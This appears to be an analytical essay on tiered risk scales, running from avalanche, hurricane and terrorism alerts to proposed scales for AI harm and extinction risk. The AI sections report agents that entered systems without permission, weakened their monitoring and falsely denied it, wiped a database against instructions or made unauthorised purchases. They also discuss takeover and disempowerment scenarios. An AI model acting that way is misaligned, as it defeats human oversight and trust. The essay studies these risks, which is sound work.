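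Some researchers would drop Extreme, which Avalanche Canada used for only 0.1 per cent of its ratings between 2010 and 2019. Considerable would then be the third level of four, so readers who assume equal steps would take it more seriously. But warning services would have to redo their signs, courses and planning tools, and users might not adapt. In a 2009 test of new descriptions for the existing levels, people chose safer terrain at Considerable when they saw only the new text, but went back to their original choices when they saw it next to the familiar level names.

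Switzerland has added detail instead. In the winter of 2022–23, its forecasters began marking each level with a minus, equals or plus sign, then asked users what they thought, as PowderGuide's *SLF Survey* (2023) reports. In Avalanche.report's *Join in* (2026), an Alpine warning service asks the public to help make the European scale easier to understand and admits that the scale's descriptions have hardly changed since 1993.

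### A wind scale for storms that kill with water

A reader can understand a scale and still misjudge the hazard if the scale measures the wrong thing. The Saffir–Simpson scale puts hurricanes in categories 1 to 5 by wind speed alone. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) cites figures that attribute 49 per cent of hurricane deaths in the United States to storm surge, 27 per cent to rain and 8 per cent to wind. Hurricane Katrina, a category 3 storm, killed more than 1,800 people, mostly because of flooding. After Hurricane Sally, a category 2 storm with about 30 inches of rain, residents told researchers that they usually evacuate only for category 3 or above, and many said the rain had surprised them.

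Mol and colleagues tested an alternative, the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which grades wind, surge and rain separately. The overall category is at least as high as the highest of the three. It goes up by one if two hazards share a category of 3 or more, and the worst combinations reach category 6.

In the experiment, 4,000 residents of American coastal states each read warnings about ten invented storms. Everyone saw the wind speed, surge height and rainfall. Half also saw the wind category, while the other half saw the new overall category and the three separate ones. People with the new scale correctly named the main hazard in 3.7 of the ten storms on average, compared with 1.3 for people with the wind scale.

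That is a clear improvement but still a poor score, since anyone who answered "rainfall" every time would have got at least four right. Scores were low partly because the marking allowed only one answer even when two hazards were equally severe. With more flexible marking, the average across both groups rose from 2.5 to 5, and people with the new scale still scored higher. The averages also hide a split, as many people in both groups got none or one right, while many with the new scale got all ten.

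The new scale had a mixed effect on how likely people said they were to evacuate, which they rated from 1 to 5. For the four storms that the new scale put at least two categories higher, the average rating was 4.3 with the new scale and 4.1 with the old. For the two storms that had the same category on both scales, one a category 2 and the other a category 3, it was 2.7 with the new scale and 3.1 with the old. Mol and colleagues had expected no difference for those two. They suggest that labeling an eight-foot surge category 2 makes it sound less alarming.

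Whether that second result is a misreading depends on whether those people should have left. Mol and colleagues conclude that warning agencies should strongly consider a scale that covers all the main hazards. Publishing separate ratings looks justified, but researchers should first retest the fall in evacuation intent at category 3, because many people use that category to decide whether to leave. WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026) still describes the scale as a proposal.

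### Whether hurricanes need a category 6

A separate suggestion is to extend the wind scale. Category 5 starts at 252 km/h and has no upper limit. In *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir-Simpson hurricane wind scale*, Kossin and Wehner (2024) consider this a growing problem as the climate warms. Their hypothetical category 6 would cover winds above 309 km/h, according to Contant (2024). In Eos' *We've already seen category 6 hurricanes*, Kossin said that category 5 "underestimates actual risk".

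But Kossin said in Berkeley Lab's *In a warming world, climate scientists consider category 6 hurricanes* (2024) that the results were "not meant to propose changes to this scale". The aim was to raise awareness of the growing danger from wind, and Kossin accepted that a scale with a sixth category would still leave out the danger from water.

The main objection reported by the Associated Press (2024) is that category 5 already means catastrophic damage. Craig Fugate, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and two hurricane researchers saw no need for another category. They are probably right for a family deciding whether to leave, since nobody should stay for a category 5 storm anyway. A new category would be more useful for showing that the strongest storms are getting stronger, but wind speeds already show that more precisely.

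An experiment could test whether a scale raises readers' awareness. One of the storms in Mol and colleagues' experiment was a category 6, but on a scale that also included storm surge and rain. The experiment can't show how people would react to a category 6 based on wind alone, or whether they would take category 5 less seriously once it was no longer the highest.

### The terrorism alert colours

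In March 2002 the United States introduced a five-level terrorism alert: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). The government hadn't tested whether the public could understand it, according to *The Impact of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Understanding and Decision-Making* (Gulacsik, 2019). In a 2004 study that Gulacsik cites, 57.8 per cent of participants ranked the colours in an order that conflicted with the official one. Other studies found that people agree that red signals the most danger, at least in Western countries, but disagree about how to rank the other colours.

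Readers may also know the order of the colours and still not act on it. Taylor (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, notes that people in Britain broadly know the order of the weather warning colours, although some misinterpret yellow and amber. During a windstorm in 2017, people in amber areas perceived a higher risk than people in yellow areas, but the two groups did not differ in the actions they reported taking.

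Another problem with the terrorism alert was that its two lowest levels were never used; the Congressional Research Service reported that it had never been below elevated. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) gives the findings of a 2009 task force review of the system. The alert had worked reasonably well for police, fire departments and other institutions, but poorly for the public. Institutions had written plans for each level, but an ordinary person who heard "orange" had little idea what to do.

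Half of the task force wanted to keep the colours and half wanted to abolish them. Both halves agreed that any new version needed substantial reform, and advised cutting the five levels to three, with "guarded" as the normal state. They thought the level rose more easily than it fell. In their executive summary, which Security Debrief published, they recommended that any alert return to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher.

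The government dropped the colours in 2011. Under the replacement, described in the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*, officials issue an alert when there is a credible threat and give the public whatever information they can. The review reflected the judgement of officials and security experts, so it is weaker evidence about readers than an experiment would be, but it suggests testing a scale separately on each audience.

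### The same risk in words, colours and numbers

Gulacsik's own experiment compared several ways of expressing the same risk. In it, 489 University of Washington students decided whether to shelter from tornadoes in 40 simulated storms. They received seven forecasts for each storm and marked the chance of a hit on a line from "impossible" to "certain". The true chance never exceeded 40 per cent. This table shows by how many percentage points they overestimated it.

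| Forecast format | Average overestimate | Overestimate when the true chance was 25–40% |
|---|---|---|
| Words ("watch" or "warning") | 22 | 34 |
| Colour (green, yellow or orange) | 22 | 42 |
| Colour and a percentage range | 15 | 34 |
| Percentage range | 9 | 25 |
| Single percentage | 6 | 18 |

On these figures, students who saw orange for a 30 per cent chance would have estimated it at about 72 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to words and colours, because those students never saw a number and had to guess one. Comparing the two groups that were given ranges is fairer, because both saw the same numbers. Adding a colour raised the average overestimate from 9 points to 15.

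Students tended to expect more damage when a tornado was more likely, even though the instructions said that all the tornadoes would be equally strong. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022) report in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, the published version of the experiment, that this confusion was worst with colours, which the students also trusted least. Words led to the most cautious choices, but sheltering had a cost, and students who saw numbers made better decisions overall.

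Most of the students lived in a state where tornadoes are rare, so people in Oklahoma might respond differently. The experiment tested tiers of probability, not severity, so it supports stating the probability of each outcome as a number but doesn't show that numbers would work better than tiers for severity, which is much harder to quantify.

Colour design can also affect how much risk readers see. In *The effect of modifying the Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlook scale*, Reed (2024) surveyed 1,409 American adults and found that they saw more risk in the same storm forecast when its colours formed a continuous scale instead of separate blocks. The IPCC's burning embers diagrams also use colours that fade into each other, so readers might see more risk in them than in a plain table of the same temperatures.

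### A test for a new scale

Published experiments of this kind on the Torino scale or INES are hard to find, and the 2005 rewording of the Torino scale was a response to complaints. Testing needn't take long, since Mol and colleagues recruited their 4,000 participants online within a week. A designer could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit a separate group for each audience, such as officials, journalists and the general public.
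2. Shuffle the names of the tiers and ask people to put them in order without seeing the definitions. Any swap is a misreading.
3. Show the definitions and ask people to assign ten short cases to tiers, including a few close to a cutoff. A misreading is any tier other than the one that follows from the definition.
4. Ask how many cases in one tier would be as bad as a single case in the next. If the scale specifies a ratio, an answer more than about twice or less than half of it is a misreading. If the scale is only ordinal, the correct answer is that nobody can tell from the tiers, and a confident number is a misreading.
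5. Tell half of the group that an outcome in some tier has a 2 per cent chance of happening, and the other half that it has a 50 per cent chance. Ask both how bad it would be if it happened. If the second half rate it as worse, they are confusing likelihood with severity.
6. Ask what people would do or recommend at each tier, and compare their answers with what the designer intended.

The designer should decide before testing what error rate is acceptable, and test enough people to estimate the rate precisely. With 35 people, as in the avalanche ordering task, a success rate of 74 per cent is consistent with a true rate from about 58 to 86 per cent. With 200 people, the margin would be about six points either way.

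If readers put the tier names in the wrong order but classify cases correctly once they see the definitions, the names need to change. If they misjudge the spacing between tiers, stating the ratio in words is better than moving the cutoffs, because equal steps would cover a much narrower range of harm. If they confuse likelihood with severity, the probability should appear as a separate number next to the tier.

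If people understand the definitions but keep disagreeing about the same few cases, the cutoffs need to change, because the boundary may divide outcomes that belong together. Two tiers that everyone treats alike can usually be merged, unless a different audience needs the distinction. Any revised version needs testing with new readers, who should see it exactly as the public will, including any old labels that remain.

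## Judging the tiered scales already proposed for extinction risk and AI harm

Researchers have proposed several tiered scales for extinction risk and AI harm. Some grade outcomes, while others grade the chance of a disaster, the evidence that AI systems are escaping human control, or what an AI model can do. Two scales that both run from 1 to 5 can therefore measure very different things.

### Bostrom's grid

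Bostrom derived his concept of existential catastrophe from a grid that grades outcomes by scope and severity, with cutoffs defined only in words. The highest severity tier, "crushing", means death or a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. Existential catastrophes therefore include both extinction and futures in which people live on indefinitely in dismal conditions.

Elsewhere the grid often can't rank two outcomes. A war that kills most people alive but does later generations no lasting harm is crushing, but only global in scope. A permanent loss that every later generation can live with is wider in scope but only endurable. Each outcome is worse on one axis, and the grid has no rule for weighing scope against severity. It can mark out a single corner without such a rule, but a designer who wanted one ordered set of tiers would have to add one.

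### Six colours for extinction risk

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger 2017; published in *Futures* in 2018) proposes a counterpart to the Torino scale, meant to cover every threat to human survival. The scale grades forecasts. Most of its six colours stand for a range of probabilities that a type of disaster will cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Each colour also corresponds to a level of action from a list by Tonn and Stiefel.

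| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Level of action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Under 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and similar programmes | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
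| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control, strict regulation | AI that people can't control |
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | A crisis like the Cuban missile crisis |

The colours from green to orange each cover a hundredfold range, since experts can rarely estimate such probabilities more precisely. Purple, the top tier, has no range and stands for urgency rather than a larger disaster than red.

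Many disasters would probably leave survivors, so Turchin and Denkenberger convert such disasters into a chance of extinction. They assume that a global catastrophe, which kills at least a billion people, has at least a 0.01 probability of leading to extinction, and that a collapse of civilisation has a 0.1 probability of leading to an existential catastrophe. For example, they estimate a 1 per cent chance each year that world food production falls by a tenth, which could kill a tenth of the population. The chance of at least one such shortfall in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Multiplying by 0.01 gives a 0.6 per cent chance of extinction, which is orange on their scale.

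The colours depend heavily on these two assumed probabilities. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance that nuclear war causes a collapse this century at around 10 per cent, which makes the chance of an existential catastrophe 1 per cent, or orange. But they also quote Luke Oman, who modelled nuclear winter and put the chance that a severe one would leave no survivors at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. With his figures, the chance of extinction would be 0.0001 to 0.001 per cent, which is green. The two results aren't quite comparable, because a collapse could ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. Even so, a reader who sees only "orange" can't tell that it rests on a guess, or that a different guess would move nuclear war two colours.

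The treatment of AI is harder to defend. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that we don't know the probabilities of the most serious risks, such as AI, but we do know the level of prevention they need. They therefore chose the colour for AI to match the action they thought it required. This is circular if policymakers use the colour to decide how much to do. Someone who doubts that AI calls for rationing and strict regulation would learn nothing from its red rating.

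The preprint's combined table of size and probability lists AI that doesn't share human goals among disasters that would destroy all life on Earth, and gives it a probability of 1 to 10 per cent. That probability would normally be rated orange. A disaster larger than human extinction may justify red, but Turchin and Denkenberger offer conversion factors only for smaller ones.

They defend broad tiers by pointing out that an asteroid with a 5 per cent chance of hitting the Earth would call for nearly the same response as one with a 25 per cent chance. That seems right, but if the asteroid were large enough to kill everyone, their scale would rate a 5 per cent chance orange and a 25 per cent chance red, and those tiers call for very different levels of action.

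Turchin and Denkenberger also suggest that a danger may need to move up one colour if people have to act within about five years. This would move AI to purple, which would mean organising the economy as if for war. They write that AI would also be purple if people were sure it would arrive within 100 years and would probably turn out badly, although they otherwise reserve purple for immediate danger.

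The scale works best for natural hazards, because geologists and astronomers have records of how often those happen. For AI, the colour mostly reflects a recommendation about how hard to work on prevention. That recommendation may be worth publishing, but it is better labelled as one and shown next to the disputed probability estimates.

### Five levels of harm

The most widely applied scale for AI harm began as a way to sort incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a framework for describing AI harms but left severity to later versions. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that adds severity ratings and assigns them with a language model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses such a system to grade harm in 13 categories, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. It started with ten categories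 and later added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents, but the reports are voluntary, so they may not be representative. The Initiative also warns that grading incidents one at a time misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

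*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, used an earlier ten-category version to grade forecasts. Three of the categories show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2, minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
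| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The survey was a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 points over the five levels to show how likely each level of harm was in the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that they would add pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

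Spreading points has a clear advantage over choosing a single level. An expert who expects moderate harm but sees a real chance of disaster can express both. The study also reports an average severity for each risk, which loses much of this information:

| Risk | Average severity, 1–5 | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
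| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These figures assume no new precautions. The averages are almost identical, but the chance of catastrophic harm is about two thirds higher for dangerous capabilities than for false information.

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With pragmatic precautions, five still had more than a 10 per cent chance, and all 24 had at least 5 per cent. The "catastrophic" tier starts at $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, so these figures are not forecasts of the end of civilisation. The tier would include the Fukushima accident, which Wheatley and colleagues estimate cost about $165 billion, as well as human extinction. Two experts could each give the tier 20 points, one thinking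 of expensive cyberattacks and the other of a pandemic that kills billions, and their answers would look identical in the results.

The top tier is also much easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths. Its cutoffs are a million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 a death. At the $6 million a death that Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents, a million deaths would equal $6 trillion, sixty times the financial cutoff.

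The researchers acknowledge several of these problems. They suggest authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also raised the financial cutoff for catastrophic harm from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But they left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

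The wording of the question adds another uncertainty. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, reports that it asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over five years. Minor and severe harms could both occur in that time, but experts had to divide 100 points among the levels. Some may have graded the worst single event and others the total harm. A risk that cost $20 billion a year would be catastrophic only if graded by its five-year total.

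Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher cutoff produced much lower estimates. They defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, and forecasters put the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Part of the difference probably comes from who made the forecasts, since specialists in AI risk tend to give higher estimates than people with a record of accurate forecasting. But a large part could come from the cutoff, and the survey can't show how much because it has no tier between a million deaths and extinction.

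The 18 results can't simply be combined either. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. The researchers warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated. Some also overlap. For example, using an AI system to make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

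The survey is still useful for comparing risks that experts considered under the same definitions. It supports the claim that they take large-scale harm from AI seriously, but not any particular probability of extinction or lock-in.

### Deciding when an incident needs an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose using the same five-level scale to decide when countries should respond together to an AI incident. An assessor works through eight criteria:

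1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's parameters, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should grade them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at level 4 or above?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
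7. Did it cause irreversible harm that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Each incident falls into one of three classes: escalate, alert or discard. The third criterion triggers escalation even if nobody has been harmed yet. For most other incidents, escalation requires severe harm that spreads across borders. INES also covers near misses but caps them at level 3. Gomez and colleagues instead follow the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

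The criteria were tried on ten documented incidents. Five were escalated, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used an AI coding tool. Two led to alerts, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI.

Two of the escalated cases reached level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any category under the severity scale's numerical definitions. In one, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. The other concerned psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had estimated that around 500,000 people a week who used ChatGPT showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases after considering each pattern of incidents as a whole, so the result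 seems to depend more on their judgement than on the scale.

The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale adds one level when two hazards share a category of 3 or more. This rule would have put both AI cases at level 4. It would need testing, because several types of AI harm may be the same injury described in different words, and the rule would then count that injury more than once.

Chatbot harm also lacks a clear beginning or end. A permanent state of emergency would soon mean nothing, but regulators who waited for a single severe incident might never respond. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which track their usual losses from fraud and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would likewise respond to an unusual rise in the rate of harm. This looks sensible for harm that people can count every week. A slow transfer of power from people to AI systems would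 be harder to track this way, because the level regarded as normal might shift with it.

### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that definitions of "loss of control" ranged from an AI system that cheats on a test to one that nobody can ever stop. They worried that officials who used the term for minor failures would seem to be crying wolf. They proposed three degrees:

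- **Deviation:** the system causes limited harm and is fairly easy to stop.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the system causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can eventually contain it.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Their examples of deviation include an AI system that wiped a company's database after people had told it not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

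The boundaries are based on a review of 130 works, which found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only the 12 scenarios whose cost could be estimated were kept. Half of these costs came from existing estimates for similar disasters, and the rest from new, rough calculations. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction. The others included engineered pandemics, infrastructure failures and a large war.

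Stix and colleagues then plotted the 12 on a chart of severity against persistence, meaning how difficult the harm is to interrupt. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. A 2011 American government assessment had counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and they adjusted that figure for inflation.

The 12 scenarios don't show that this is the right place for the line. The cheapest costs about $30 billion, more than twenty times the line, so a line at $5 billion or $20 billion would separate them from present-day failures equally well. Cheaper scenarios may also be missing because people who want to warn of a serious danger have little reason to describe a small one in detail.

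The chart's two axes are a more serious problem. Stix and colleagues couldn't estimate persistence separately, so they used the same cost for both axes. Every scenario therefore has equal severity and persistence, and the chart contains no more information than a single line. A short war that destroyed several cities and a minor failure that lasted for decades could cost the same and land on the same point. Stix and colleagues acknowledge the substitution and consider the two measures nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. But severity and persistence can differ enormously for long-run outcomes, since an outcome that lasts forever may do little damage at first.

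Cost is also a poor measure of extinction. The most expensive scenarios come to about $550 trillion, or less than $70,000 for each person alive today. That figure can hardly include the value of future generations. This doesn't matter much on the chart, because extinction would be at the top anyway, but it makes the figure unsuitable for calculating how much worse extinction is than a war.

The largest omission is human disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose their influence over the future. Stix and colleagues excluded it as too uncertain. A world run by AI systems could be very productive, so the economic cost of disempowerment might be small or even negative. It is also unclear which degree would cover it. The loss would be permanent, so it can't be bounded, but people would still be alive, so it might not be as severe as possible. Their upper boundary, existential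 catastrophe, could include disempowerment, but in their scenarios they illustrate the strict degree only with extinction.

The distinction between deviation and the other two degrees is still helpful because it lets a regulator discuss an unauthorised purchase without suggesting that humanity is about to lose control of its future.

### Warning levels

Another scale grades how much evidence of lost control has accumulated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and drift in a model's behaviour. The warning levels depend mainly on where these signs appear and how often.

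| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

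In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents that provide a test for such scales. They involved AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In some, agents entered computer systems without permission or weakened the monitoring they were under. At least one agent then falsely denied what it had done.

These incidents seem to justify at least level 3, because there were several and they had features in common. That assumes that an agent's work inside the company counts as real use and not as research, which the definitions leave unclear. Whether they reach level 4 depends on how many of its four conditions an incident has to meet. A case that combined unauthorised access, evasion of monitoring and deception would qualify if one is enough, but probably not if all four are necessary, since the incidents were hardly widespread. A false denial also isn't necessarily strategic concealment,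 because a model can misdescribe its actions without planning to hide them.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of the scale's creators separates level 3 from level 4 by a different test, whether people can still reverse the situation. OpenAI could stop its agents and change its safeguards, which suggests level 3. Reversibility is a good cutoff, but the published definition of level 4 doesn't mention it, so two officials could give the same incident different levels depending on which explanation they had read.

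The levels also depend on trouble building up gradually. If an AI system behaved well until it could take over, the world would stay at a low level until shortly before the disaster. The Institute expects gradual loss of control, which is worth monitoring for, but a low level shouldn't reassure anyone who fears a sudden takeover. Level 5 covers everything from extinction down to a national emergency with few ways to contain it.

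### Tiers for what a model can do

AI developers have their own tiers, which are easy to confuse with grades of harm. OpenAI's "Critical" rating in cybersecurity, for example, means that a model has reached the company's highest tier of dangerous ability in that field, not that it has done critical damage or probably will. A very capable model kept in a secure laboratory might harm nobody, while a much weaker one that millions of people can use may produce abusive images on a huge scale.

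A capability tier helps people judge how much harm a model could do, but a forecast also requires some idea of how people will use the model and what will restrain it. Similarly, forecasting an asteroid impact requires the asteroid's orbit as well as its size. Stix and colleagues emphasise where people deploy a system, which tools it can use and what it has permission to do. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or how advanced these would have to be. Until researchers agree, nobody can reliably convert a developer's tier into a level on a scale of outcomes.

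### Four outcomes compared

The table grades the same four outcomes on each scale to show where the scales differ most. The first is an invented AI failure that costs $150 billion but kills nobody, and the economy recovers. The second is Parfit's war, which kills 99 per cent of people, though the survivors eventually rebuild. The others are a permanent world dictatorship and extinction. For Turchin and Denkenberger's scale, the table uses the size classes from their combined table instead of their colours, because the colours also depend on probability.

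| Outcome | Bostrom's grid | Turchin and Denkenberger | Five-level harm scale | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion failure | Endurable, not existential | Too small to include | Catastrophic | Bounded |
| War that kills 99% | Crushing, not existential | Global catastrophe or collapse of civilisation | Catastrophic | Bounded, if people regain control |
| Permanent dictatorship | Existential, if the loss is drastic | No clear class | Catastrophic | Unclear |
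| Extinction | Existential | Human extinction | Catastrophic | Strict |

The five-level scale puts all four outcomes in one tier. This does little harm in a tracker of past incidents, none of which has killed close to a million people, but it makes the scale unsuitable for the long-run future. Turchin and Denkenberger's classes separate death tolls better, but because they rank disasters by deaths, they have no obvious place for the dictatorship. Of the four scales, only Bostrom's grid gives the dictatorship a reasonably clear place, in the same cell as extinction.

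## Drafting and testing a tiered scale for long-run AI outcomes

A scale for the long-run outcomes of AI would have to distinguish extinction from an expensive accident and have a clear place for a permanent dictatorship. The trial scale in this table is meant to do both. It is an illustration, not an established scale, and nobody has tested it on readers.

| Tier | Name | Best attainable value permanently lost | Reason for the choice |
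|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recovered | None, because civilisation fully recovers | Separates disasters that end from losses that don't |
| 1 | Slight | Up to 0.1% | Ends at the figure MacAskill and Assadi use for "grand challenges" |
| 2 | Small | 0.1–1% | A tenfold step limits the relative error |
| 3 | Substantial | 1–10% | Covers lasting losses that the binary concept ignores |
| 4 | Major | 10–90% | Raters can hardly tell a 60% loss from a 65% one |
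| 5 | Near-total | 90–100% | Starts at Greaves's suggested cutoff for existential catastrophe |
| 6 | Worse than none | Over 100% | Keeps losses without a limit out of the other tiers |

Raters would follow four rules:

- Grade the outcome as if it had happened, and give its probability separately, so that doubts about the odds don't affect the tier.
- Count losses over the whole period in which life from Earth could survive, because a shorter horizon would hide slow ones.
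- State the ethical view behind the rating, because the same facts can lead to different tiers.
- Publish the number of deaths next to the tier, because a war could kill most of humanity and still be in tier 0.

Tier 0 needs a test for recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe is not existential if people survive, keep or can restore enough of civilisation, and have or can regain meaningful influence over their future. Recovery doesn't have to bring back today's institutions or technologies. Tier 0 is stricter because people must actually recover, not just be able to. A permanent change can't be in tier 0 even if a rater thinks it did almost no harm, so tier 1 starts just above zero.

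Raters also have to say what the future would have been like otherwise. A regime that removes 5 per cent of the future's value is in tier 3 if the future would otherwise have been the best attainable. If the future would otherwise have had only a tenth of that value, the same regime removes 0.5 per cent of the best attainable value and is in tier 2.

### An earlier scale with seven tiers

A published scale for long-run outcomes already exists. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares and Bensinger sort futures into seven tiers:

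- **Strong Utopia:** at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value.
- **Weak Utopia:** less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations.
- **Pretty Good:** at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- **Conscious Meh:** worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience.
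- **Unconscious Meh:** the same range of value, with little or no conscious experience.
- **Weak Dystopia:** worse than an empty universe.
- **Strong Dystopia:** about as bad as physically possible.

Most of these cutoffs are examples instead of percentages. That makes them easier to picture, and a rater can say that a future is worse than a universe of fairly happy lives without putting a number on either. But the two "Meh" tiers cover the same range of value, so they differ in the kind of outcome they describe, not in severity. Weak Dystopia also covers nearly everything between an empty universe and the worst one possible.

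Soares gave a probability for each tier in four scenarios, including one in which people build superintelligent AI that doesn't share their aims. For the scenario in which people never develop advanced AI, Soares combined three simpler forecasts, giving a 50 per cent chance that aliens eventually take over, 30 per cent that AI built by aliens does, and 20 per cent that people keep control. Soares called the numbers rough and off-the-cuff but thought they were more informative than words like "likely". Anyone using the trial scale could combine forecasts the same way.

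In the comments, one reader tried to fill in the forecast but gave up because the essay didn't say whose idea of value to use. The answer was that readers should use their own. That lets everyone take part, but two people's forecasts are comparable only if both say what they value.

### Six cases and two raters

Two hypothetical raters hold different ethical views. The impartial rater adds up the wellbeing of all conscious beings, human or artificial, and cares about power only if it affects wellbeing. The human-centred rater values a continuing human civilisation, whatever its size. Half of that value depends on how well people live and half on whether they direct their own future. This rater gives no weight to artificial minds. Both raters assume that the future would otherwise have been the best attainable.

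| Case | Impartial rater | Human-centred rater |
|---|---|---|
| A month-long blackout across a continent | 0 | 0 |
| A pandemic that kills 500 million people, followed by full recovery | 0 | 0 |
| A locked-in regime that costs 5% of the future's value | 3 | 3 |
| People live as comfortably and in as great numbers as they would have, but AI systems hold all power permanently | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone dies, and conscious AI systems build a civilisation as large and happy as humanity's would have been | 1 | 5 |
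| Everyone dies, and nothing follows | 5 | 5 |

The raters agree on four cases, but they agree about the regime because the case description states the size of the loss. Real raters would have only the facts and would have to estimate the loss themselves. Suppose the regime lowers everyone's wellbeing by 5 per cent and takes away a third of people's say over their future. The impartial rater counts a loss of 5 per cent, while the human-centred rater averages the two losses and gets about 19 per cent, which is tier 4.

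The disagreements also affect forecasts. Suppose both raters think there is a 60 per cent chance of no lasting loss, and a 10 per cent chance each of the regime, comfort without power, extinction followed by a happy AI civilisation, and extinction followed by nothing.

| Tier | Impartial rater | Human-centred rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 10% |
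| 5 | 10% | 20% |

The human-centred rater reports a 30 per cent chance of tier 4 or worse and the impartial rater 10 per cent, although they expect the same events. Forecasters should therefore publish the probability of each concrete outcome as well as of each tier, so that readers can assign the outcomes to tiers using their own values.

### Comfort without power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed case for assigning a high tier to outcomes in which people live well but have lost control. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need human work. If AI systems do the work better, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

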